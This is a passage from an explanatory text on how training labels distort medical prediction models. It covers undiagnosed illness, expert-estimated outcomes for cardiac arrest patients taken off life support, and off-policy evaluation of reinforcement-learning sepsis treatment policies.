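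Some health systems predict hospital use instead of cost. A model at UC Davis Health in California predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or an emergency visit in the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) audited the model on 114,311 people. Relative to its predictions for White patients, the model underestimated hospital stays among Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients, and it also underestimated them among people in disadvantaged areas. But the audit compared predictions with actual visits, so it could not detect whether some groups go to hospital less often than they need to. The cost algorithm nearly passed the equivalent test, which compares predicted costs with actual costs.

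Auditing the label itself requires a separate measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, requires this measure to come from outside the model's data pipeline and to be independent of the training label. Clinicians must also be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of service use. A model passes if its scores have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with the measure. If no suitable measure exists, the result is for information only and does not count as a failure.

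A smaller sample may be enough for a first check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a tool called AEquity to the three labels from the 2019 study. With 1,024 records (3% of the available data), the tool could identify which label minimised the bias.

US law focuses more on a tool's inputs than on the label it predicts. A federal rule, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), requires health-care providers to look for decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The 2019 algorithm would be covered because it used age and sex, not because it predicted cost. A tool that predicted cost from diagnoses alone might not be covered by this requirement, though the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply. The American College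 of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the government's enforcement plans as unclear. In June 2026 the US health department announced that the rule's core protections remained in effect after a court ruled against its gender-identity provisions (HHS, 2026).

### Illness that nobody has diagnosed

Health labels also depend on access to care, because an illness enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. If Anna and Beth each have five chronic illnesses but Beth's doctors have found only three of hers, a count of recorded illnesses ranks Anna first, just as cost did. Blood test results in hospital records only partly avoid the problem, since doctors decide whom to test.

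In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how often disease goes unrecorded. They used UK Biobank, a research project that tested participants' blood when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test, and analysed 186,449 people with linked medical records. Among those with results in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of a diagnosis or treatment. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. Of the people whose anaemia was unrecorded at enrolment, only 31% had it in their records five years later.

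Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a test. When only 10% of them could be tested, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on the blood tests. The shortfall grew to 48% for more severe anaemia, so it is not explained by borderline cases, which doctors may reasonably leave unrecorded. A single abnormal result, however, does not establish a disease.

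The groups that lose out differ between diseases. Doctors recognised anaemia more often in the most deprived participants and in non-white participants. For diabetes, training the model on blood tests raised the share of undiagnosed cases it found among non-white participants from 32% to 89%. To find them, it selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those it selected had diabetes-range results.

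The 2019 study would therefore have understated the illness gap at the same score (4.8 conditions against 3.8) if doctors at the hospital missed more illness in Black patients, and overstated it if they diagnosed Black patients more readily. But blood tests and blood pressure also showed Black patients to be sicker, so differences in diagnosis are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Waiting for later diagnoses does not solve the problem either. Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models and found that the one that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at identifying who had blood results in the anaemia range at the start. Training on a label that combined blood results with recorded diagnoses recovered part of the lost performance. Coots and colleagues built a similar label for diabetes from a national health survey, combining a blood test with a question about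 past diagnoses. The survey staff arranged the test, so the label did not depend on who could get a doctor's appointment.

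## Cardiac arrest patients taken off life support: expert estimates in place of lost outcomes

American hospitals admit more than 150,000 people a year after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and around 70% of them die before discharge, according to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025). Many arrive in a coma. Over the next few days, doctors try to work out whether the patient can wake up. If they think the patient can't, most families choose to withdraw life-sustaining therapies such as mechanical ventilation, and the patient dies.

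*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose tests suggest severe brain damage. His family and physician decide to let him die, which may well be reasonable. But the prognosis is a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that it helps to bring about the outcome it predicts, so if it is wrong, nobody will ever find out.

Let Y be 1 if a patient regains consciousness and leaves hospital alive, and 0 otherwise. Y(withdraw) is 0 for almost everyone, just as Y(jail) was 0 for missed court dates, so the unknown is Y(continue). The bail records had a visible gap, but Hans's hospital file records a death, which looks the same as one that no treatment could have prevented.

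### What a model learns from these deaths

Most research has assumed that patients taken off life support would have done badly anyway, as Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, point out. Under that assumption, a patient gets the label 1 only if doctors continued support and the patient then recovered:

P(label = 1 | x) = P(continue | x) × P(recover | continue, x)

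The first factor, how often doctors continue life support, depends on the doctors' decisions. Suppose 20% of patients with certain test results would recover with continued support. One hospital continues support for 80% of them and another for 20%, and neither can tell who would recover. The recorded recovery rate will be 16% at the first hospital and 4% at the second, although their patients have the same chance of recovering with support. If doctors at the second hospital see a forecast of 4% based on its records and start continuing support for only 10% of such patients, the recorded rate will fall to 2%.

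Checking the model's accuracy would not expose the problem. Suppose a useless model gives 100 of these patients random scores, and the hospital withdraws support from the 50 with the lowest. All 50 die, while 10 of the other 50 recover. A randomly chosen survivor now has a 78% chance of having scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who died. If support had continued for everyone, that chance would have been 50%. The radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues works the same way. They prove for a simple case that if a treatment helps everyone and a hospital starts reserving it for patients with good forecasts, the model's ranking accuracy cannot fall.

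*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, a 2023 review, adds that a decision to withdraw life support can become a self-fulfilling prophecy long after doctors made it. Withdrawal may have been right when no treatment could help, but a model trained on those deaths will keep predicting death even after treatment has improved.

The simplest alternative is to leave out patients who were taken off life support, but the model is then likely to be too optimistic about them, like a bail model trained only on released defendants. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This weakens the feedback loop, but the less weight those deaths get, the closer the result is to leaving the patients out. *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data*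 (2023) instead treats withdrawal of life support as a separate outcome, competing with waking up and with dying of other causes. This avoids confusing withdrawal with failure to recover, but it predicts whose support doctors will withdraw without estimating which of those patients would have woken up if support had continued.

Bounds that assume nothing about the missing outcomes, like those for bail, don't help either, because they are too wide. In the cohort that Elmer and colleagues studied, the share of patients with a good outcome could be anywhere from 26% to 86%.

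### How 38 experts rated the missing outcomes

Elmer and colleagues tried to estimate the missing outcomes using expert judgement. Their cohort, from one American medical centre between 2010 and 2022, included 1,431 patients who had died without anyone learning whether they could have recovered. They recruited 38 specialists from around the world, each of whom met at least two of three criteria: long clinical experience with such patients, recent publications on their care, or a leading role in a large trial.

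Groups of three or four experts met by video for an hour at a time. A presenter took them through each patient's history, including the original brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and looked up answers to their questions in the health record. Each expert then independently estimated the probability that the patient would have regained consciousness and survived to discharge if life support had continued. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates, or about 14 minutes per estimate.

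The experts answered on a seven-step scale. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) later converted the answers to single numbers to train models on them.

| Expert's answer | Probability of recovery | Number used in training |
|---|---|---|
| No chance | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial chance | Above 0, up to 1% | 0.01 |
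| Very small chance | Above 1%, up to 5% | 0.05 |
| Small chance | Above 5%, up to 10% | 0.10 |
| Moderate chance | Above 10%, up to 25% | 0.25 |
| Good chance | Above 25%, up to 50% | 0.50 |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | 0.75 |

Elmer and colleagues checked the experts' estimates in two ways. They showed 34 cases to the same experts again at least a year later, and the median change was zero steps. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The median answer for these patients was "more likely than not", and no expert answered lower than "good chance". However, the summaries of these 30 cases ran up to the day of discharge, which must have made recovery easier to recognize. Testing experts on recovered patients also can't show whether they can tell a 1% chance of recovery from a 5% chance, and most of the cases were at the low end of the scale.

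Many clinicians consider withdrawing life support appropriate when the chance of recovery is below 1%. In 36% of the cases, every expert put the chance below 1%, and in 16% every expert put it at 1% or more. In the remaining 48%, the experts disagreed about whether it was below 1%. The study's main finding is that in 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. That figure depends on how many experts reviewed each case, because each additional reviewer makes it more likely that at least one will give an estimate that high.

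The estimates may be too low. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in a field where many overly pessimistic predictions go undetected. Experts from the hospital that treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders, either because they were defending local practice or because they knew it better.

### Training on outcomes and beliefs together

Shen and colleagues used these ratings to train models on 2,497 patients from the centre's registry. They call 1,068 of them certain cases because the hospital record shows whether they recovered. Of these, 726 recovered and 342 were still unresponsive at discharge or brain-dead. The other 1,429 are uncertain cases. In this group, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 562 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers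 count them as uncertain partly because doctors may have held back some treatments.

Each uncertain case has three to five expert ratings, and its label, p̃, is the average of the converted numbers. If three experts answer "no chance", "trivial chance" and "moderate chance", p̃ is (0 + 0.01 + 0.25) / 3, or 8.7%.

The model is a small neural network that takes a patient's recorded traits x and produces one probability of recovery, f(x). Training minimises

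L = L_certain + λ × L_align

L_certain measures the error on patients with known outcomes. It is a weighted average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. For a forecast of a 90% chance of recovery, −log(q) is 0.11 if the patient recovers and 2.30 if not. Patients with poor outcomes count ω times as much as those who recovered, because they are the model's main source of real information about what a very low chance of recovery looks like.

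L_align is the squared gap between the model's forecast and the experts' average, (f(x) − p̃)², averaged over the uncertain cases. The number λ sets how much weight that gap gets, and at λ = 0 the experts' estimates have no effect on the model. Shen and colleagues trained 42 versions, with ω from 1 to 32 and λ from 0 to 4.

They also evaluate the forecasts separately for the two kinds of label, which mean different things. For cases whose outcome is certain, they report ranking accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who recovered has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who did not. They also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, where lower is better. For uncertain cases, they can report only the average absolute gap between the forecasts and the experts' average estimates. Every forecast comes from a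 model that was not trained on that patient's data.

| Model and labels | Ranking accuracy (certain) | Brier score (certain) | Gap from experts (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, certain cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, ω = 8, λ = 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, ω = 32, λ = 4 | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Decision trees, certain cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
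| Decision trees, expert averages added | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Decision trees, uncertain cases labelled 0 | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |

The three neural networks rank patients similarly well, but their probabilities differ. For patients with uncertain outcomes, the first network's probabilities differ from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, and the third's by only 5. That closer agreement makes the third network less accurate on patients whose outcomes are known, where its Brier score is 0.407 (lower is better). This is much worse than forecasting 50% for everyone, which would score 0.25. Since 68% of these patients recovered, forecasting 68% for everyone would score about 0.22.

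Part of this damage comes from the weight ω rather than the experts. If 68 patients recover in a group of 100 certain patients, counting each of the 32 failures 32 times gives 68 recoveries against 1,024 failures, so the best forecast of recovery under that objective is 6%. The weight divides everyone's odds of recovery by 32, which lowers the probabilities without changing their order, so the ranking accuracy barely changes.

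The decision trees give a clearer estimate of how much the expert labels reduce accuracy, because they don't use this weight. Adding the experts' averages to the training data raised the Brier score from 0.120 to 0.173 and cut the gap from 0.405 to 0.164. So there is a trade-off, but it is smaller than the extreme setting suggests. It probably arises in part because the models have much less information than the experts had. Their inputs are early facts such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, without brain scans or EEG. If a patient who recovered and a patient the experts gave almost no chance have the same inputs, the model has to give both the same probability.

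The last row of the table shows that a smaller gap does not always mean a better model. Labelling every uncertain case as a failure brought the trees closer to the experts' averages (0.140) than training on those averages did (0.164). Most expert ratings were in the two lowest categories, so a model can score well by giving every patient a low forecast. Those forecasts would be too low for the 225 patients to whom every expert gave a chance above 1%. Shen and colleagues found that strong alignment pushed the forecasts for this group down towards those for everyone else.

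Converting the answers to numbers introduces a bias in the other direction, because it uses the top of each interval. For the patient with p̃ of 8.7%, the midpoints would give 6% and the bottoms 3.3%. When Shen and colleagues compared the same forecasts with averages based on the bottoms of the intervals, the gap rose to 0.438 for the first network and fell to 0.045 for the third, so the third network's gap was still smaller. They did not retrain the models on these lower numbers, though, and the choice can matter a great deal near the 1% line. If all the experts answer "trivial chance", the patient's label is exactly 1% using the tops of the intervals and zero using the bottoms.

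Averaging the experts' estimates also causes trouble at the threshold. If two experts answer "no chance" and a third answers "small chance", the average is 3.3%, which is above the threshold and matches nobody's opinion. Elmer and colleagues caution that experts may reason from fundamentally different views, which would make their average meaningless, and suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates might give a credible range.

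### What the choice of label does to individual patients

Schoeffer and colleagues studied how much these choices matter for a single patient. They used data on 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after being taken off life support, and ratings from the same panel. They trained ten models that differed only in how they handled those 1,650 patients. They left these patients out of some models and labelled them all as failures in one. In another, they gave each of them the outcome of the most similar patient who had stayed on life support. For the rest, they used the experts' ratings in various ways. All ten models had a ranking accuracy between 0.921 and 0.927 on patients with known outcomes.

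The models' predictions for the withdrawn patients differed widely. The model trained with deaths labelled as failures gave 52% of them a chance of recovery of 1% or less. That share was 30% for the model trained without withdrawn patients, 7% for the model that used every expert's rating, and 0.6% for the model that used only the most optimistic rating for each patient. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

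The models also ranked patients differently, so raising or lowering all of one model's probabilities would not make the models agree. One patient's chance was above 70% under the model trained on the most optimistic ratings and below 5% under the one that copied similar patients. For another patient it was the other way round.

The 19.6% figure includes disagreements with some crude methods, and adding more models to the comparison can raise it but not lower it. Many of the most extreme conflicts involve the model that copied similar patients. Only nine patients had a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less when deaths counted as failures but more than 10% when the label was the experts' average. Yet two of the most common practices, ignoring withdrawn patients and labelling them as failures, conflict to that degree for 111 patients, and no test on known outcomes can settle which is right.

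Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that developers should predict something else that would still help doctors, such as how experts assessed similar patients, and show where those experts disagreed. This would at least describe the label accurately. A doctor who reads "three specialists disagreed about cases like this" is less likely to mistake an opinion for an observed recovery rate.

### Real outcomes from places that keep treating

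In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors rarely withdraw life support, so researchers can observe what happens to patients who would probably have died after withdrawal elsewhere. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared such patients with 497 people in two international trials whose doctors withdrew support more than 72 hours after the arrest. They matched patients on their estimated risk of withdrawal and on the number of warning signs they had from European guidelines, such as absent reflexes or certain EEG patterns.

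Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two warning signs. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more signs was living independently six months later, so the true rate of independent recovery is probably below about 0.7%. For this group, labelling a death after withdrawal as a failure to recover seems close to correct, at least if recovery means independence. However, Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors who cannot withdraw support may still treat a patient less intensively when they expect a poor outcome.

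Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 17% to 18% of all the patients taken off life support would have made a good recovery with continued support, all of them patients with fewer than two signs. The American ratings were much less optimistic, with every expert putting the chance below 10% in 86% of cases. The two groups of patients differ too much for a direct comparison, since the American cases include early withdrawals and deaths from organ failure. The 17% to 18% estimate may also be too high, because doctors in the trials could have withdrawn support from patients who looked worse than their files suggest. When the researchers matched all eligible patients, including those who stayed on life support, the rate of good outcomes was about the same (31% to 32%) whether or not the country allowed withdrawal.

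A German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), found less evidence that patients who could have recovered were taken off life support. It followed 101 patients who were still comatose three days after their arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. The researchers also examined 39 patients they had excluded because of early withdrawal. On every test, these patients' results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly under continued care. This suggests that doctors mostly withdrew support from patients who would have done poorly anyway, though a comparison of group averages could miss a few who might have recovered.

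The German data also include five patients who recovered after having exactly one warning sign in the first week. By the second week, four of them had none. If doctors delay the decision about life support for patients like these, some will wake up, and the hospital's records will contain their observed outcomes instead of an expert's guesses.

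## Sepsis treatment records: learning what to do from what doctors did and who survived

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Withdrawing life support is a single decision, but doctors treating sepsis adjust a patient's fluids and drugs many times over several days. They give intravenous fluids to raise the patient's blood pressure, and if fluids are not enough (a condition called septic shock), they add drugs called vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that hospital mortality from septic shock is over 40% and that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated.

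Intensive care units record the doses each patient receives, frequent measurements of the patient's condition, and whether the patient survives. These records contain thousands of examples of different doses followed by survival or death. But each patient has only one outcome after many decisions, so a training method has to determine which doses contributed to it.

### How a hospital stay becomes training data

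Komorowski and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2018 with the AI Clinician. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system was trained on data from 17,083 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care admissions in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Komorowski's team split each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of patients in similar condition. The system suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor for each block.

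Most later studies have kept the four-hour blocks. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) describes a typical recent setup. The state summarises 38 facts about the patient, such as age, vital signs and lab results. The action is the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the next block, each divided into five levels, which makes 25 possible actions.

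| Level | Fluid in four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Under 500 mL | Under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to 999 mL | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1,999 mL | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

The reward is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, with no reward at the steps in between. Reinforcement learning works backwards from this outcome to give each earlier decision a value. In an invented example, 95% of patients in a "stable" state survive, as do 40% of those in a "failing" state. If 60% of patients who get a certain dose become stable and 40% start failing, the dose has a value of 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 73. If another dose leaves half of patients stable and half failing, its value is 67.5, so the system ranks the first dose higher. It then uses these values to score the doses one step earlier,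 and so on back to admission. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

The percentages come from patients whose doctors chose the dose for a reason, so a confounder can distort the values at every step.

The AI Clinician's main result came from patients whose records the researchers had held back from training. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was significantly lower when prescribers had followed the system's suggestions, and takes this as evidence that such systems far exceed the lifetime experience of human clinicians. The comparison cannot support that conclusion. If the system usually suggests moderate doses and doctors give much higher ones to patients who are collapsing, the patients whose doses differ most from its suggestions will be the sickest. More of them will die,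 even if the choice of dose makes no difference.

### Reweighting old records to evaluate a new policy

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new way of deciding would have performed from records made under an old one. The standard method, importance weighting, counts a patient more heavily if the new policy would have been likelier than the doctors to choose the treatment the patient got. With π for the new policy and μ for the doctors' policy, a patient's weight is a product over all the steps of the stay:

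w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' rewards G:

V = Σ wG / Σ w

Suppose doctors make two decisions about each of 100 similar patients, and each time they give a vasopressor to 20% of them at random. The new policy would give it 80% of the time. Each dose a patient received multiplies that patient's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each decision not to give the drug multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

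| Treatment at steps 1 and 2 | Patients | Survived | Weight of each | Total weight | Weight of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, drug | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| Drug, none | 16 | 12 | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| None, drug | 16 | 12 | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| None, none | 64 | 48 | 1/16 | 4 | 3 |

Under the doctors, 76 of the 100 patients survived. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 91%, but this estimate depends on the four patients who got the drug twice. If one of them had died, both figures would have been 75%.

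The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would give similar precision:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here it is 100² / 1,056, or about 9.5 patients out of 100.

Longer stays make the problem much worse because the ratios multiply. If a policy always picks one particular dose and doctors pick the same dose half the time, only about one patient in 1,000 will have received treatment that matches the policy for ten steps in a row. All the others get a weight of zero. Sun and Tang avoid zero weights by evaluating a softened policy that follows the doctors' estimated habits 10% of the time, so the policy they evaluate differs slightly from the one they trained.

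Learned policies often differ from doctors' decisions. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time and gave no treatment at all about 25% of the time, while every learned policy recommended no treatment less often than doctors did. Differences remain even when a model is trained only to copy doctors' doses. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, and its effective sample size was 2.46 out of 500 patients, because small differences at each step compound.

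Sun and Tang credit Gottesman and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare with the lesson that a system should not learn to recommend a treatment in situations where the data contain no examples of its use. Unrecorded confounders can make the estimate wrong even when the effective sample size is large.

The main alternative to weighting is fitted Q evaluation, which trains a second model on the records to predict the eventual reward under the new policy. It uses all the patients, but its predictions are extrapolations for doses that doctors rarely gave.

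### An interval for doses that doctors rarely gave

A public benchmark called ICU-Sepsis turns the MIMIC-III records into a simulated patient on which researchers can test any policy. It has 713 states and 25 actions, each a choice of dose. Of the 17,825 combinations of state and action, only 2,238 (13%) occurred more than 20 times in the records, so the designers had to make up the effects of the rest. By default, a rare action has the average effect of the common actions in the same state, but users can choose to make every rare action fatal instead.

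*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. Under the default rule, a policy that picks doses at random saves 78% of simulated patients, about the same as the doctors' own policy. Under the other rule, the random policy saves less than 1%. The doctors' policy falls to 42%, because 48% of simulated stays include at least one rare dose.

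They propose reporting a range of possible survival rates for each policy, like the bounds on how many jailed defendants would have missed court. The lower bound assumes that every rare dose kills the patient, and the upper bound, which assumes that every rare dose cures, is higher by the probability that a patient receives at least one. This puts survival between 42% and 89% under the doctors' policy, and between 1% and almost 100% under random dosing. One policy is certain to be better than another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

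Alif and colleagues applied this test to policies from 20 training methods. The data alone settled 6.6% of the comparisons in which at least one policy used rare doses. The share rose to 46.3% when they assumed that rare doses are no better than the average of the common ones. But half of the conclusions that needed this assumption would fail if rare doses had even 9% of their largest possible benefit. Without the assumption, none of the policies in a separate set of 19 was certain to beat either the doctors or random dosing.

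These intervals depend on the benchmark's figures for common doses being correct. On a simulator where Alif and colleagues knew the true figures, all 152,237 conclusions that passed the test were right. When they instead estimated the figures from a limited number of simulated patients, as anyone working with hospital records must do with real ones, some conclusions that passed were wrong. Confounding would add further errors that the intervals do not cover.

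### How time steps can reverse cause and effect

Sun and Tang cite a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician in which Jeter and colleagues objected that four-hour blocks could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Blocks can also put events in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal from 8:00 to 12:00 but falls at 13:00, so the doctor starts a vasopressor at 13:20. The training data pair the 8:00 to 12:00 block, as the state, with the dose in the next block, as the action. The fall is also in that next block, so a system trained on this record learns that a doctor gave a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure and that the pressure then fell, as if the drug had caused it.

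Pairing measurements with doses from the same block creates the opposite error, because a measurement taken after the dose can look like the reason for it.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured these distortions in the records of intensive care patients on insulin. When a change of insulin dose followed a glucose reading within the same block, the block reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and longer blocks did so more often.

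They then trained three algorithms on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes. Every system trained on four-hour blocks performed worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than systems trained on the original timings. The researchers could also run each system in the simulator and compare its actual results with those predicted by fitted Q evaluation. On data in blocks, the predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual ones. The size of this error may be different for sepsis, because the simulated clinician acted at random intervals regardless of the patient's condition, while real doctors act sooner when a patient is deteriorating. But the error is in the data, so an evaluation that uses the same blocks is unlikely to reveal it.

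Shorter steps reduce the distortion but make the estimates less precise. Sun and Tang trained policies on the same 18,377 hospital stays with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. In estimates from old records, the policies with one- and two-hour steps performed best overall, but the differences were small. On hourly test data, the one-hour policy had an estimated score of 95.8 and the two-hour policy 96.3, compared with 93.3 for the eight-hour policy and 94.1 for the doctors. The uncertainty ranges of the three policies overlap. Out of about 2,760 stays, the one-hour policy had an effective sample size of 341 on test data in eight-hour steps but only 48 on hourly data, because more steps mean more ratios to multiply.

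### What a data release has to preserve

Researchers can choose shorter time steps only if their data still contains the original times. Hospitals and database owners often simplify records before releasing them, and no amount of extra data can make up for some of the details they remove. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) identifies exactly which details matter for a single decision.

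Suppose a hospital discloses only that 200 patients had low blood pressure. Half were getting worse and half were recovering, and doctors gave a vasopressor to a random half of each group. The table shows how many patients survived in two hypothetical scenarios.

| Trend (not released) | Treatment | Patients | Survivors, world A | Survivors, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | Drug | 50 | 50 | 30 |
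| Getting worse | No drug | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Recovering | Drug | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Recovering | No drug | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The released file is the same in both worlds, with 80 survivors among the 100 patients who got the drug and 80 among the 100 who did not. A policy that gives the drug only to patients who are getting worse would save everyone in world A and 60% of patients in world B, so no one can calculate its value from the file.

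Lee and colleagues prove that a release is sufficient exactly when, for each action the policy uses, the ratio π(a | h) / μ(a | h) is the same for all the patient histories h the release merges into one record. In the example, the ratio for giving the drug is 1/0.5 = 2 for patients who are getting worse and 0 for those who are recovering, so the release is not sufficient. The same release would be sufficient for evaluating a policy that gives everyone the drug, because that ratio is 2 for both groups, and the answer is 80%. Whether a release is sufficient therefore depends on which policies people will want to evaluate with it.

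When a release fails, its owner can add a label that splits the merged records. In 24 tests with data from a recommendation system, Lee and colleagues found that a label with up to 64 values reduced the remaining ambiguity in comparisons between policies by a median of 93%. They did not test sepsis data, but the AI Clinician's 750 states also merge patients with different histories. Researchers who had only those states could not, in general, evaluate a policy that treats patients in the same state differently.

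### When doctors stop trying to save the patient

Doctors lower a vasopressor dose when a patient is recovering, but also when the family and medical team have switched to comfort care and expect the patient to die. If the file does not record that switch, the two decisions look the same.

Suppose 100 patients have the same dangerous test results, and 20 of them are receiving comfort care, which the records don't show. Doctors lower the dose for all 20, and all of them die. Doctors also lower it for 20 of the other 80. Among those 80, 70% survive whether or not their dose is lowered. A system that imitates doctors will learn to lower the dose for 40% of patients with these results, although doctors lower it for only 25% of the patients they are trying to save. A system that learns from survival will instead treat lowering the dose as deadly and learn to avoid it, because only 14 of the 40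 patients with lowered doses survived (35%), compared with 70% of the rest.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tested models trained on MIMIC-III for the first of these errors. One model predicted doctors' doses from the patient's measurements and previous doses. A second was not given previous doses, gave less weight to common dosing patterns, and learned from estimated rewards. Ren and Liao replaced real test patients' lactate levels with 15 values from low to very high, leaving everything else unchanged. Lactate usually rises when the circulation is failing, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment.

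As lactate rose, the second model increased treatment by about 10%. The first reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly reversed the reduction at the most extreme levels. Yet the first model did better on the usual measures, so a hospital relying on them would not have noticed how it responded to lactate. The first model's average squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the second, and it scored 65.3 points against 63.4 on fitted Q evaluation.

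Ren and Liao plausibly attribute the pattern to comfort care, but the records have no labels for the goal of care, so the researchers could not remove patients receiving comfort care and check whether the pattern disappeared. The models also differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell what corrected the problem. Changing lactate alone can also produce combinations of measurements that no real patient has. The experiment is stronger evidence that standard scores miss a dangerous response than it is evidence of what caused that response.

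### A language model proposes and a value model chooses

Pei and colleagues tried to combine imitation with learning from survival. They trained a language model on MIMIC-III to predict the doctor's dose from a patient's measurements, written as text. At each four-hour step, it proposes eight doses, possibly with repeats. A separate value model, trained on survival, picks the one with the highest estimated value, preferring doses on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. Choosing only from the language model's proposals limits how far the system can stray from doctors' habits.

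They tested the system on the records of 500 other patients. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, minus a small amount for longer stays. The table gives fitted Q estimates and doubly robust estimates, which use importance weights to correct the fitted Q predictions.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the doctors' own policy | 0.667 | 0.567 |
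| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 |
| Language model alone, imitating doctors | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| Language model with value model | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Numerical model with value model | 0.880 | 0.711 |

The main result, estimated from old records, is a gain of 0.214 over the doctors (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). There are good reasons to doubt it. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and the method gave random dosing a value of −1.498, which is below the lowest possible score of −1. The size of the gain is also hard to believe. Each death avoided adds about 2 to the total reward, so a gain of 0.214 would mean roughly 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where only 15 per 100 died. Pei and colleagues warn against reading the result as a change in mortality.

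The estimated gain was smaller in 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, at 0.058, with an interval that includes zero (−0.043 to 0.172). An ordinary numerical model did about as well in place of the language model (last row of the table), so the language model was not the source of the gain. Pei and colleagues think the language model's main advantage is that doctors can read the system's inputs and recommendations in clinical terms.

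### Rewards from discharge summaries

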